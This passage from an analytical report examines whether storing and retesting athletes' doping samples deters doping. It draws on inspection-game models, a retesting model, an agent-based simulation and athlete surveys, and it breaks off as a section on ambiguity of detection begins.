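Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, describes a simple version with one athlete, one agency and a perfectly accurate test. The agency pays for every test and suffers a loss when doping goes undetected, because it cares about the harm to sport. The table applies invented numbers to his model, including the benefit of 40 and the punishment of 100 from the earlier examples.

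| | Agency tests | Agency does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete stays clean | athlete 0, agency −10 | athlete 0, agency 0 |
| Athlete dopes | athlete −60, agency −10 | athlete 40, agency −100 |

Suppose nobody dopes. The agency is then wasting 10 on every test, so it stops testing and athletes start to dope. That gives the agency a reason to test again, athletes go back to competing clean, and the cycle starts over. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning, has both sides acting at random with particular probabilities. Testing costs the agency 10 whatever the athlete does, and not testing costs it 100 times the probability that he dopes, so the agency is indifferent when he dopes 10% of the time. The athlete is indifferent when the agency tests 40% of the time, because 40 − 0.4 × 100 = 0. In general:

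probability of doping = cost of a test ÷ harm from undetected doping

probability of a test = benefit of doping ÷ punishment

The punishment appears only in the second formula. If it doubles to 200, the agency needs to test only 20% of the time to keep the athlete indifferent, and he still dopes 10% of the time. If athletes doped any less than that, tests would no longer be worth their cost, the agency would stop testing, and doping would pay again. The harsher punishment saves the agency money without making the sport any cleaner. (Kirstein's text has doping rising with the harm it causes, but his formula gives the opposite.)

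Real tests miss many dopers. If a test catches a doper with probability θ, it prevents only that fraction of the harm, so the first formula becomes:

probability of doping = cost of a test ÷ (θ × harm from undetected doping)

With the same numbers, a test that catches 80% of dopers leaves 12.5% of athletes doping, and one that catches half leaves 20%. If the test catches fewer than 40%, the formula no longer applies, because doping pays even when the agency tests every time, and everyone dopes. Storing samples could help here, since a retest may catch dopers the first test missed and raise the overall chance of catching one above 40%. If the first test already catches more than 40%, retesting reduces doping only if it makes each doper cheaper to catch. For example, if storing and retesting a sample doubled both the chance of catching a doper and the cost of testing, the share of athletes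 doping would stay the same. Agencies therefore have good reason to choose which samples to retest by risk, as the ITA did with those from Rio.

*On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which two athletes compete for a prize and an agency can test the winner. In equilibrium, the probability that the winner has doped equals the cost of a test divided by the value of a positive result to the agency. If that ratio is 0.19 and the athletes are equally talented, 19% of winners have doped, compared with 10% of all athletes. If one athlete is better, the favourite is more likely to dope, and the agency is more likely to test the underdog if he wins.

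The result depends on how the agency benefits from a conviction. Berentsen and colleagues assume that the punishment harms the athlete without benefiting the agency, which fits a ban. They note that if the agency kept the fine, larger fines would reduce doping, because the agency would have more reason to test.

Punishment also matters in their second game, in which the agency asks the loser whether the winner doped and tests the winner only if the loser accuses him. In this model a doped athlete always beats a clean one, so a loser who doped knows that the winner did too and earns a reward for accusing him. With the same test costs and a very small reward, 10% of athletes dope if the punishment is nine times the value of the prize, and 5% dope if it is 19 times. Punishment deters doping here because an athlete's risk of a test depends on his rival's behaviour, which the agency's budget does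 not affect. Retests that follow a tip, like those for THG, resemble this game more than they resemble random inspection.

### Will the agency keep its promise?

In the inspection game, the agency decides each time whether a test is worth the money. Kirstein contrasts this with the approach of the economist Gary Becker, in which the authorities fix a rate of testing and the athlete responds to it. Suppose the agency in the table commits to testing 41% of the time. Doping then brings the athlete 40 − 41 = −1, so he stays clean. Testing only one percentage point more often cuts doping from 10% to zero, because the athlete knows that the agency will keep testing at that rate. Harsher punishment also becomes useful again, since a punishment of 200 would let the agency achieve the same result by testing 21% of the time.

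This kind of commitment means testing even when a test no longer seems worth its cost. Berentsen and colleagues doubt that an agency can do this. They think that enough money could win the fight against doping, but that the expense would be hard to justify once everybody was clean. A government may well cut funding after thousands of tests come back negative.

Storing samples makes an agency more tempted to skip the tests it promised. By the time a retest is due, the athletes will have decided years earlier whether to dope, and the results cannot change those decisions. The agency could spend the same money on testing athletes who are still competing, and its director may not be the person who promised the retests. The Code permits retests for ten years but does not require them.

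An agency could commit itself to retesting by paying in advance. Westmattelmann and colleagues mention that some laboratories and testing services offer flat fees covering analysis, storage and retesting. If the agency paid a nonrefundable fee when it collected the sample, cancelling the retest later would save it no money. It could also let another body decide whether to retest. Kirstein cites research on tax audits in which a government benefits from delegating them to an independent authority. The ITA might play that role for the IOC, as long as the IOC can't easily call off a retest. An agency that publicly retests samples every few years also gives the next generation of athletes some reason to believe that it will do so again.

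Kirstein's second model also shows that commitment is still needed when tests are free but sometimes wrong. If the agency believed that every athlete was clean, it would conclude that any positive result was a mistake and acquit. Athletes who expected this would dope. The model has three equilibria, all of which include some doping.

In the equilibrium with the least doping, the agency never punishes after a negative result and only sometimes after a positive one. Suppose that 1% of clean athletes and 20% of dopers test positive, and that the agency dislikes a wrongful conviction as much as it values a correct one. About 4.8% of athletes then dope, and a test that caught 40% of dopers would halve that. The size of the punishment again makes no difference to the share who dope, provided it is large enough for the equilibrium to exist. Anti-doping organisations have less freedom over whether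 to punish than Kirstein's agency, because a confirmed positive normally leads to a case whatever they privately believe, but they have more choice about which samples to test.

### Organisers who would rather not know

The agency in these games wants to catch dopers, and its only reason to test less is the cost. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) considers what happens when a positive test also hurts the people who ordered it. It adds spectators, sponsors and broadcasters to the inspection game as customers who can abandon a sport after a scandal.

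If customers stay whatever happens, the game works as before. In Buechel and colleagues' example, an organiser facing a doped athlete gets a payoff of 8 from testing and 5 from not testing. If the athlete is clean, the organiser gets 6 from testing and 7 from not testing. In equilibrium, athletes dope 25% of the time.

Now suppose that customers leave after a scandal, which reduces the organiser's payoff from catching a doper from 8 to 4. Not testing is then better for him whatever the athlete does, so the customers' readiness to punish doping removes his reason to look for it. He never tests, and every rational athlete dopes. The customers stay because they never see a scandal.

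Buechel and colleagues also model customers who suspect that a lack of scandals means a lack of testing. In that version, about 59% of athletes dope. These percentages come from invented payoffs, so they are not estimates of real doping. Their order matters more than their exact values, since customers who react to scandals make doping more common in both versions.

Customers do sometimes leave after doping cases. German public television stopped its live coverage of the 2007 Tour de France after a German rider's doping case. It later resumed coverage, but its market share for the race fell from 13% in 2008 to about 9% in 2009, and it dropped the Tour again in 2012. The sponsor Phonak left cycling after a doping case involving its team leader, Floyd Landis. Buechel and colleagues acknowledge that most other sports have not seen similar withdrawals. The examples also can't show that fear of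 losing customers made anyone test less.

The same conflict of interest could affect stored samples, because only WADA or the organisation that ordered the collection can direct a retest. At a major event, that organisation may have the most to lose from a scandal. Delay could reduce the conflict, since an organiser that has already sold the tickets and broadcasting rights has less to fear from a positive result eight years later. But this also gives the organiser a reason to put off retests until few people, perhaps including the athlete, care much about the result.

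Buechel and colleagues recommend telling customers how much testing took place, including tests that came back negative. Customers can then abandon events that don't test, and an equilibrium without doping becomes possible. In their example, a 25% probability that customers leave when they see there were no tests is enough. But the equilibrium in which everyone dopes also remains possible unless customers insist on seeing tests. For retesting, the equivalent would be to publish how many stored samples the laboratory had reopened, as well as how many athletes it had caught.

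### A model built for stored samples

Goetsch and Salzmann (2018), in *The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement*, model retesting as a game between an anti-doping agency and an athlete. The agency moves first, announcing how many years it will store samples (T) and the probability that it will retest each one (q). The athlete then chooses how heavily to dope (x), from zero to a maximum of γ, so he can respond to a threat by doping less as well as by stopping.

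The formulas that follow are a reconstruction from the assumptions and results that Goetsch and Salzmann describe. The probability that a retest detects the drug is:

p = xT ÷ (γβ)

Here β is the number of years that detection technology needs to reach its full power. Heavier doping is easier to detect, and so is doping in a sample that the agency has kept for longer. The athlete's expected payoff is:

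αx/r − cx − q × p × e^(−rT) × (F + αx/r)

The first term is the present value of earning an extra αx every year forever, at a discount rate of r. The second is the cost of doping, including the damage to his health. The third is the threat of the retest, which, if it catches him, makes him pay a fine, F, and lose all his later gains from doping. The factor e^(−rT) discounts that loss because it is T years away.

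The agency has a budget, M, which has to cover k1 for each retest and k2 for each year of storage. Waiting makes a retest more likely to succeed but leaves less money for retests. Goetsch and Salzmann simplify the discounting by replacing e^(−rT) with 1 − rT, and the solution is then:

T* = M ÷ (2k2)

q* = M × k2 ÷ [k1 × (2k2 − rM)]

x* = (r ÷ 2α) × [4γβ × k1 × k2 × (α/r − c) ÷ M² − F]

The first formula means the agency should spend half its budget on storage and half on retests. The table shows what happens as the budget grows, using the illustrative values r = 0.05, α = 1, c = 2, γ = 1, β = 10, F = 50, k1 = 1 and k2 = 0.1.

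| Budget | Years in storage | Probability of a retest | Doping intensity (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 58% | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 67% | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 76% | 0.24 |
| 1.2 | 6.0 | 86% | 0 |

Without retesting, this athlete would dope as much as he could. A budget of 0.9 barely changes his behaviour, but a budget one third larger stops him completely. Extra money is so effective in this range because it pays for both longer storage and more retests. The exact figures depend on the simplified discounting. Without it, the best storage time at a budget of 1.0 is about 6.3 years, and the doping intensity is about 0.30, a little over half the figure in the table.

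Goetsch and Salzmann conclude that retesting reduces doping and that a planned scheme works better than purely random retests. They also find that the best storage time does not depend on the size of the fine or on how fast detection technology improves. The finding about technology is surprising, but it follows from their assumption that tests improve by the same amount every year. Faster progress then makes every storage time more effective in the same proportion, so the best one stays the same. Real progress often comes in jumps. When the test for CERA arrived, it made sense to retest the Beijing samples immediately, regardless of any planned date.

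More money can also backfire. In the example, the agency can afford to retest every sample once its budget reaches about 1.33, so any further money can only buy longer storage. Goetsch and Salzmann say that an agency above this threshold will either leave money unspent or store samples for too long. Storing them for too long gives an athlete who dopes more years to profit before the retest and delays the punishment. They add that a real agency could spend the surplus on research or better laboratories.

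The retesting delay that deters doping most depends on the athlete's patience. When the agency retests every sample, the strength of the threat depends on T × e^(−rT), where T is the delay in years and r is the athlete's annual discount rate. The threat is strongest when T = 1/r. As long as detection keeps improving, that is 20 years at a discount rate of 5% and four years at 25%. In the example, tests stop improving after ten years, so waiting longer only delays the punishment.

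Below the threshold, delay does not weaken deterrence, because Goetsch and Salzmann apply the same discount rate to the athlete and the agency. A later retest deters the athlete less, but it also costs the agency less in present value, so the agency can afford more retests, and the two effects cancel exactly. The sceptics' main objection therefore applies only once the agency is retesting everything. In this model, a more impatient athlete even dopes less, because the gains from doping are spread over the rest of time. That assumption does not fit an athlete who dopes to win a medal this summer.

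### Commitment, retirement and rivals

This model assumes that the agency always carries out its announced plan. By year T it has no reason to, because its only aim is to reduce doping and the athlete has already doped or stayed clean. If the agency could change its mind, it would save the money and not retest the stored samples. An athlete who foresaw this would ignore the announcement and dope at full intensity. In the inspection game, by contrast, the agency gains something from catching a doper.

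The athlete also never retires. If the retest catches him, he loses his extra earnings from that day on, and these are worth up to 20 in the example. Now suppose that he has four years left in his career and the agency retests after five. He has no more earnings to lose, so his payoff becomes:

gains over four years − cx − q × p × e^(−rT) × F

Only the fine can still deter the athlete. Doping at full intensity brings him gains with a present value of 3.6 and costs him 2, for a net gain of 1.6. With a budget of 1.0, the fine must exceed about 6 to deter him. If the fine were 4, the most he could gain in those four years, he would still dope at full intensity.

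The fine of 50 in the example would still stop him. He is easier to deter with a fine than the athlete who never retires, because he has fewer years of gains left. But 50 is a very large fine, equal to fifty years of gains from doping at full intensity. For a retired athlete, who loses little from a ban, F is mostly the loss of his medals, his reputation and any prize money the authorities can recover.

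The 2018 model also includes only one athlete. *The Impact of Contest Dynamics on Ex Post Doping Audits* (Goetsch and Salzmann, 2019) adds a second. In this version, the agency's best plan depends on the number of athletes but not on the prize or how evenly matched the athletes are, even though the contest affects how much they dope. This is convenient for an agency that has to write one storage policy for many events.

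Other models of competition disagree about whether stricter enforcement helps. In *Cheating in contests* (2016), more monitoring can lead athletes to train less, and it can increase doping if drugs are a substitute for legal effort such as training. O’Sullivan finds in *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests* that sanctions proportional to the prizes can always produce an equilibrium without doping, even though detection is uncertain. His game has two athletes but no agency that could respond to harsher sanctions by testing less, which is probably why punishment works in his model and not in Kirstein's.

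Finally, for simplicity, Goetsch and Salzmann leave out the ordinary test right after the competition. This suits drugs that no laboratory can yet detect, but for other drugs the first test already deters some athletes, and retesting can only add to that. Because the model compares storing samples with not testing at all, it probably exaggerates how much a real agency would gain by starting to store them.

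### A simulation run 20,000 times

The 2025 simulation by Westmattelmann and colleagues is an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated individuals follow set rules and researchers observe how the group behaves. In each period, athletes decide whether to dope. They compete with rivals for prize money and may have to give a sample for a first test. Older athletes retire and younger ones replace them.

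The athletes come in four types. The rational type (40% of the population) weighs the pros and cons of doping, while the suggestible type (30%) follows its social circle. Another 20% refuse to dope because they think it is wrong. The remaining 10% may dope by accident, for example because they do not understand the rules.

After each competition, the agency tests the top three athletes and seven others chosen at random. A test catches a doper 20% of the time. The agency stores some of the samples and retests them later with better methods. According to the article, a retest catches a doper 20% of the time after two periods, 30% after four and 40% after eight. The article also gives a rule that the rate rises by ten percentage points every two periods, which would make it 50% after eight. There are no false positives.

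Westmattelmann and colleagues ran the model 20,000 times, with between two and ten samples stored for between two and eight periods. With four samples stored for four periods, which they treat as the status quo, 26.15% of athletes doped and the agency caught 0.95%. More samples and longer storage both reduced doping, with storage time having the larger effect. The number of samples affected detection more than storage time did.

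The size of the effect is easy to miss. Westmattelmann and colleagues summarise the runs with this equation:

share who dope (%) = 44.78 − 0.38 × √samples − 0.62 × √periods

A similar equation gives the share of athletes the agency catches. The table shows what the two equations predict for the weakest policy, the status quo and the strongest policy.

| Retesting policy | Share who dope | Share caught |
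|---|---|---|
| 2 samples, 2 periods | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 samples, 4 periods | 42.8% | 1.1% |
| 10 samples, 8 periods | 41.8% | 2.2% |

Moving from the weakest policy to the strongest makes detection about five times as common, but it reduces doping by only about 1.5 percentage points. Even if the whole change came from the rational athletes, doping among them would fall by about four points. The effects are statistically significant, but 20,000 runs can make even a tiny effect significant.

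Westmattelmann and colleagues report that retesting explains 9.5% of the variation in doping between runs. This figure looks about ten times too high, because the t-statistics in the same table imply roughly 0.9%. The same calculation for detection gives 10.5%, which matches the figure they report for it.

The middle row is also puzzling, because the equation predicts that 42.8% of athletes dope under the status quo, but the status quo runs produced 26.15%. For detection, the equation's 1.1% is reasonably close to the 0.95% from the runs. Retesting can't explain the gap in doping, since at that level it takes only two percentage points off the constant of 44.78. The runs behind the equation may have used different settings for something else, such as fines or bans, or the constant may be wrong. The article does not explain the gap.

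The coefficients don't support the conclusion that a modest retesting programme prevents almost 19 percentage points of doping. A reader could easily draw that conclusion by comparing the status quo of 26.15% with the 44.78% that Westmattelmann and colleagues describe as the level of doping without any retesting.

Westmattelmann and colleagues argue that their model is realistic because its detection rate is close to the real rate of positive tests. But the rate of positive tests doesn't establish how common doping is, so the match is weak evidence that the model gets deterrence right. The simulated level of doping is also above the range where they place most estimates.

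A larger problem is that the researchers programmed the simulated athletes to respond to risk. Rational athletes take the chance of punishment into account, and retests become more powerful the longer the agency waits, so longer storage predictably reduces doping. Westmattelmann and colleagues infer that the greater certainty of punishment outweighs the delay, but that result depends on how much weight the program gives to each. If the researchers had made every athlete ignore consequences more than a year away, the same simulation would have shown almost no deterrence from stored samples.

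A simulation can still be useful for comparing policies, and the small effect in this one is informative because its assumptions favour retesting. It assumes that agents respond to risk, tests improve on schedule and the agency never skips a retest, yet doping fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Westmattelmann and colleagues, whose work WADA funded, write that the results should not count as empirical evidence and that no long-term dataset links how agencies store samples to later violations.

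## What athletes say about tests of stored samples

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study whether real athletes respond to retests as the simulated ones did. Two studies separate the chance of being caught at a competition from the chance of being caught later through a stored sample. Athletes in both gave later detection less weight, about half as much as detection at a competition in one study and about three quarters as much in the other. Most other surveys cover testing in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about stored samples.

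### What would Kim do?

In *What Would Kim Do*, Huybers and Mazanov (2012) asked athletes to predict what Kim, an invented athlete considering a banned drug, would decide in different situations. *Social psychology of doping in sport*, a research review for WADA by Backhouse, Whitaker and colleagues (2016), lists this among the studies of elite Australian athletes.

*Effects of situational costs and benefits on projected doping likelihood* (Ring, Kavussanu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Huybers and Mazanov ran their experiment. They first held focus groups with athletes and coaches to learn what influences an athlete's decision to dope. They then showed each participant eight pairs of situations and asked in which Kim, a hypothetical athlete, was more likely to take the drug. The situations combined up to twelve kinds of detail, such as the money at stake, the side effects, who was encouraging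 Kim and what the penalties were. Detection at the event and detection in the future were separate details, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

A paired choice has an advantage over a direct question. An athlete asked directly can easily say that stored samples worry him, because he doesn't have to weigh that worry against anything else. If one situation offers Kim more money and the other a lower chance of later detection, the athlete has to decide which matters more.

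Westmattelmann and colleagues (2018) report that the athletes in this experiment treated later detection as only half as strong a deterrent as detection soon after the sample was taken. The researchers call this surprising but give neither the coefficients behind the figure nor a margin of error, so "half" is best taken as approximate.

An example shows what half could mean. Researchers usually analyse such choices with a logit model, which gives each situation a score for how tempting it is:

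chance of choosing situation A = e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

Here A and B are the two scores, and every detail adds to a score or subtracts from it. Suppose a high chance of detection at the event subtracts 1, compared with a low chance, and a high chance of later detection subtracts 0.5. If two situations differ only in the chance of detection at the event, 27% of athletes will pick the one with the high chance as the one in which Kim dopes. If they differ only in the chance of later detection, 38% will. The figure would be 50% if athletes ignored detection, so later detection still changes a fair number of answers with half the weight.

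The experiment can't show how many athletes a retest would stop. Participants had to pick one situation from each pair even if they thought Kim would dope in both or in neither. Their answers therefore rank the deterrents without measuring how strong each one is. A deterrent with half the effect of another could still stop many athletes if the other is strong. Participants also had many details to compare and may have skipped some, and a threat years away is probably easy to skip. An athlete with months to think about a real decision might not overlook it.

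### Rating one threat at a time

Ring and colleagues adapted these materials for 210 athletes from British colleges and clubs. They renamed the athlete Jo and used 23 short situations, each with a single detail. Participants rated how likely Jo was to take the drug, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely). The table gives average ratings for the three risks that had both a low and a high version.

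| Risk to Jo | Low chance | High chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on the day of the event | 4.48 | 1.36 | 3.12 |
| Later detection from a stored sample | 3.93 | 1.55 | 2.38 |
| A ban after a positive test | 4.04 | 1.41 | 2.63 |

Measured by these gaps, later detection had about 76% of the effect of detection on the day. It had about the same effect as a £75,000 fine, which lowered the rating by 2.40 points compared with no fine. Only four situations put Jo off more than a high chance of later detection: a high chance of detection on the day, a high chance of a ban, the £75,000 fine and an increased risk of death.

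Participants' ratings of stored samples and testing on the day differed most when the chance of detection was low. They rated a low chance of detection on the day as a strong incentive to dope, second only to a gain of £75,000. A low chance of later detection from a stored sample was a weaker incentive. When the chance of detection was high, the two ratings differed by 0.19 points, which is statistically significant but small.

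The scale may hide part of the difference. A participant who gives a high chance of later detection a 1, the lowest rating, cannot give a high chance of detection on the day anything lower. If the scale had gone lower, the figure for later detection might have been below 76% and closer to the half reported for Kim.

Rating details one at a time probably makes every deterrent look stronger than it is. A fine of £2,500 cut the rating from 3.76 to 1.94, and a fine thirty times as large lowered it by only another 0.58. Ring and colleagues had told participants that the event was critical to Jo's career, and £2,500 seems unlikely to matter so much in a real decision of that kind. Participants may have taken any mention of a fine as a sign that Jo would be caught, and "high chance of detection" as a statement that doping would fail.

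Few of these athletes had much experience of the system they were judging. Only 14%, or about 29 people, had competed at national or international level. A third had competed only at club level, and the other 53% had reached county or regional level. Laboratories are unlikely to be storing samples from many of them. Ring and colleagues did not report separate ratings for the higher-level athletes, so their figures can't show whether elite athletes give later detection less weight than club athletes do. If they do, retesting is probably a weaker deterrent for the elite athletes it is aimed at.

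Both studies also told participants the chance of detection, which a real athlete has to guess. Backhouse and colleagues reviewed 212 articles and found consistent support for the view that athletes and others think detection is unlikely. An athlete who thinks the same about retests belongs in the low-chance column of the table, where Jo's rating is 3.93, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

### How far away is "the future"?

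The stored-sample situations in Ring and colleagues' questionnaire mention detection "in future" without giving a date, so one participant may have pictured a retest next month and another a retest in ten years. This matters because the sceptical argument about delay is strong if athletes discount the future at 25% a year and weak if they discount it at 5%.

Suppose that delay were the only reason why later detection counts for less. The yearly discount rate would then depend on the delay that participants had in mind:

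| Imagined delay | Discount rate if later detection has half the weight | Discount rate if it has 76% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 14% |
| 4 years | 19% | 7% |
| 8 years | 9% | 3% |

If the athletes were thinking of a retest after eight years, they were fairly patient, and the sceptics' case looks weak. If those who answered for Kim were thinking of a retest after two years, they were very impatient, and would give a retest after eight years only about 6% of the weight of immediate detection.

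The table is a rough guide, because points on a rating scale are not units of loss. Apart from the delay, an athlete caught by a retest keeps some of the benefits of winning and may already have retired, so even a perfectly patient athlete could fear a retest less than an immediate test. If so, the true discount rates are lower than those in the table. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving athletes a retest date, such as one, four or eight years after the event, and telling them whether they would still be competing.

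### What German athletes thought of more retesting

In a 2018 survey, Westmattelmann and colleagues asked the question more directly of 146 athletes who knew the system, all of them at least in Germany's national testing pool. The athletes rated anti-doping measures from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective). One measure was an increase in "follow-up controls", the survey's term for retests of stored samples.

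Athletes rated improved diagnostics highest, at 4.29. More follow-up controls scored 3.73, close to a national anti-doping law (3.75), indirect methods such as the biological passport (3.71) and more frequent testing (3.63). With 146 respondents, the margin of error on each average is about 0.2, so the order of these four measures means little. Athletes thought retesting and the other measures in this group were fairly useful, and rated them above higher fines (3.25) and leniency for dopers who confess (3.00).

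Better diagnostics scored much higher than retesting, which is slightly odd because most successful retests depend on better diagnostics. The survey did not ask athletes for their reasons. They may prefer a new test that catches a doper before the medal ceremony to one that catches him years afterwards. They may also have thought that a better method would apply to every sample, while laboratories retest only some of them.

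The survey was also too early to show what athletes thought of retesting after its biggest success. The cyclists answered in April and May 2015 and the track and field athletes a year later. The article's total of about 100 athletes caught by retests of the Beijing and London samples runs to 2017, so nobody in the survey could have known the full number. The track and field athletes had an extra year of news, but they rated follow-up controls slightly lower than the cyclists did, at 3.67 against 3.86. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the two sports differ in many other ways.

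The wording also limits what a score of 3.73 can mean. The athletes were rating an increase in retesting, and an athlete who thought the existing threat was already strong might have seen little use in more. They were also rating how well the measure works in general, so an athlete could give retesting a 5 because he believed it catches cheats, even if he doubted that it deters anyone from doping.

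### Being selected and testing positive

In a larger survey from Denmark, *Deterrence by risk of detection?*, Overbye (2016) asked 645 elite athletes about testing in their sport, though the survey does not mention storage. The likelihood of testing positive was a deterrent for 75% of them, but only 40% said the same of the risk of being selected for a test. Neither was a deterrent for 24%.

If 24% named neither risk, 76% named at least one, so about 39% must have named both. About 36% feared a positive result but not selection, and only about 1% feared selection alone. Many athletes seem to have thought that a test would probably catch a doper, but that dopers would probably not be tested.

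This is mildly encouraging for retesting. Storing a sample makes it more likely to test positive eventually, which is the risk that most of the Danish athletes took seriously. However, it doesn't make athletes more likely to be selected for testing, and those who are never tested have no stored samples. Overbye found that athletes who were tested often, and those in sports with a high risk of doping, were more likely to see testing as a deterrent. Stored samples would presumably deter the same athletes most. But the survey question was about testing in general, and most respondents were probably thinking of a result within weeks.

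*To dope or not to dope*, another article on 645 Danish elite athletes, appears to draw on the same survey, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. It asked athletes to imagine deciding whether to dope. Legal and social sanctions, side effects and moral considerations were the most effective deterrents, and a low risk of being caught was among the top incentives. This agrees with the British ratings, in which a low chance of detection on the day was one of the strongest temptations.

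Older male athletes saw fewer of the reasons as deterrents than younger and female athletes did. This fits the worry that retesting deters athletes least near the end of their careers, but the respondents' average age was only 22, so "older" may not mean close to retirement.

### Bans, medals and surprise visits

American athletes appear to find punishment a much stronger deterrent than detection. USADA sent its *2022 Athlete Perceptions Survey* (2022) to 2,918 athletes, and 994 answered. When asked what would most effectively deter them from intentional doping, 64% chose punishments and sanctions, 18% the risk of detection and 18% education.

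A choice between punishment and detection is hard to interpret, though, because neither deters anyone without the other. An athlete who answers "a ban" is presumably imagining that he has been caught. In the Danish figures, two thirds of the 24% who were deterred by neither selection nor a positive test still named the ban as a deterrent, even though a ban normally follows a positive test.

The form of the question also matters. German athletes could give every measure a high score, and their average scores were almost the same for punishments (3.67) and for measures that raise the risk of detection (3.62). (The article prints 3.38 for detection and 3.62 for communication, but the scores of the individual measures show that these two figures are swapped.) When athletes may choose only one answer, a small preference shared by many can produce a large majority.

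USADA also asked what would best deter athletes in the respondent's sport. Among the options for detection, unpredictable testing came first with 41%, ahead of more frequent testing with 21%. The result is good evidence that athletes take surprise tests seriously, but it doesn't show whether they fear retests, because sample storage was not one of the options.

The answers about punishment are more useful here, and they are discouraging. Asked which punishment was most effective, 63% of respondents chose a ban from sport, 14% chose public disclosure of a positive test, and 10% chose the loss of medals. Of these, only the last two can still hurt a retired athlete, and only about a quarter of respondents chose either one. Some caution is needed, because an athlete who has never won a medal has little reason to choose the loss of one. Retests mostly threaten medallists, and the survey's published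 results do not show how medallists answered.

In the same survey, 53% of athletes thought that the science of testing was behind athletes' ability to avoid a positive test. An athlete who believes that today's tests are easy to beat has the most reason to worry about better ones, but may also assume that laboratories will still be behind in ten years. The survey also found that 78% preferred a test that misses some dopers to one that catches them all but also accuses some innocent athletes. A retesting programme that produced even a few doubtful cases could therefore lose the support of the clean athletes it is meant to protect.

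### Answers from athletes who mostly do not dope

The results of all these surveys depend on who chose to reply. About a third of the athletes who received USADA's questionnaire returned it. In Denmark, the response rate was 43%. In Germany, the cycling and athletics federations sent their squads a link, and athletes decided whether to take part. An earlier American survey, USADA's *Nearly 900 Reveal Perceptions of Doping and Anti-Doping Efforts*, drew replies from 886 of more than 2,000 athletes.

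Athletes who answer the survey may well think better of testing than those who do not. In 2022, 92% of respondents supported USADA's mission, and those who supported it strongly were more likely to say that the agency's sanctions deter doping. If such athletes are more willing to respond, the survey will overstate how well deterrents work. Athletes who dope also have a reason not to answer questions from the body that could ban them, even if the survey is anonymous.

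Even if dopers do reply, we can learn little about them from the average. Suppose that 10% of the 146 Germans, about 15 people, were doping. If all 15 thought follow-up controls were useless and gave them a 1, the other 131 would need to average only 4.04 for the overall score to be 3.73. If all 15 feared retests and gave them a 5, the others would need to average 3.58. The published score is consistent with both cases, so it can't show whether retesting deters dopers.

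Questions about Kim and Jo are meant to get around dishonest answers. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, so an athlete who predicts Jo's behaviour partly reveals his own. Ring and colleagues encouraged this assumption by describing Jo as an athlete in the participant's sport, at the same level and career stage. Jo was also already "seriously considering" a banned drug, which makes Jo a suitable person to ask about.

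But projection works badly if athletes believe that others are less honest than they are, and many probably do. Backhouse and colleagues note that in earlier studies of competitive and elite athletes, reports of doping by others consistently exceeded admissions of personal use. Ring and colleagues' participants mostly held strong moral views, averaging 5.98 out of 7 on a scale of moral identity, which measures how much being a moral person matters to someone. Some may have described how they imagined a cheat would respond. This should distort the comparison between the two threats less than it distorts the ratings themselves, since each participant judged Jo's response to both. Ring and colleagues suggest repeating the study with questions about the participant's own behaviour.

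None of this evidence links athletes' answers to their later behavior. Backhouse and colleagues report that the field relies mainly on one-time questionnaires. Only one of the 61 studies of elite athletes in their review was an experiment, and it tested how self-affirmation affects doping decisions, not how any threat does. To learn whether stored samples deter doping, researchers would need to tell some athletes more about retesting than others, follow both groups for years, and reliably measure who dopes.

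Recent work has not filled the gap. In their 2025 article on stored samples, Westmattelmann and colleagues point out that studies of athletes' perceptions do not show how the extent of a measure affects decisions to dope. For athletes' opinion of retesting, they still cite their own German survey and report that athletes considered it "only moderately effective". The last athletes answered that survey in May 2016, about three months before Soslan Daurov gave his sample in Rio.

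## Whether keeping a test secret makes detection seem more likely

Unlike the athletes who judged Kim and Jo, an athlete deciding whether to dope has to guess how likely detection is, and if laboratories keep some of their methods secret, he can't tell how accurate his guess is. Schneier's argument depends on this doubt worrying athletes, but it could also make them more hopeful. Experiments on tax, speeding and other offences suggest that doubt deters people who think they will probably get away with it. It has much less effect on people who expect to get caught, and may even encourage them. Most athletes seem to think detection is unlikely, so secrecy should deter doping on balance, provided athletes know that laboratories are keeping some methods secret.

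### A known 10% and an unknown one

Ambiguity means not knowing the probability of getting caught. Suppose one athlete knows that his risk is exactly 10%, and another knows only that it lies between 0 and 20%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is also 10%, so an athlete who considers only the average should treat the two situations alike. Similarly, in Baker and Raskolnikov's model in *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, risk-neutral people do not care about uncertainty over detection that comes from changes in enforcement resources.

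Many people, however, do care whether they know the odds. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, explain this with a version of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 100 red and blue balls. Drawing a red ball wins $50 and drawing a blue one loses $40. With 50 balls of each colour, the gamble is worth $5 on average. It is still worth $5 if the player doesn't know the mixture and every mixture is equally likely, but people overwhelmingly prefer the urn with the known mixture, even if they have to pay for it. This preference is called ambiguity aversion.

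A simple formula shows how it might affect an athlete:

felt risk = w × highest possible risk + (1 − w) × lowest possible risk

Here w is the weight an athlete gives to the worst case. A chance of detection between 0 and 20% feels like 14% to an ambiguity-averse athlete with a w of 0.7, and like 6% to an optimist with a w of 0.3. The table shows what each would do if punishment meant a loss of 100.

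| Gain from doping | Known risk of 10% | Risk of 0–20%, ambiguity-averse athlete | Risk of 0–20%, optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | dopes | stays clean | dopes |
| 8 | stays clean | stays clean | dopes |

Secrecy deters the ambiguity-averse athlete who stood to gain 12 from doping, but it tempts the optimist who stood to gain 8 and would have stayed clean at a known 10% chance of detection. Its overall effect depends on which type is more common among athletes who are nearly undecided about doping.

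### Students who risked a fine

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, had 44 students in Jerusalem play 27 rounds of a game for real money. In each round, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take another 30 and risk being caught and fined. Taking the extra money paid more on average in every round.

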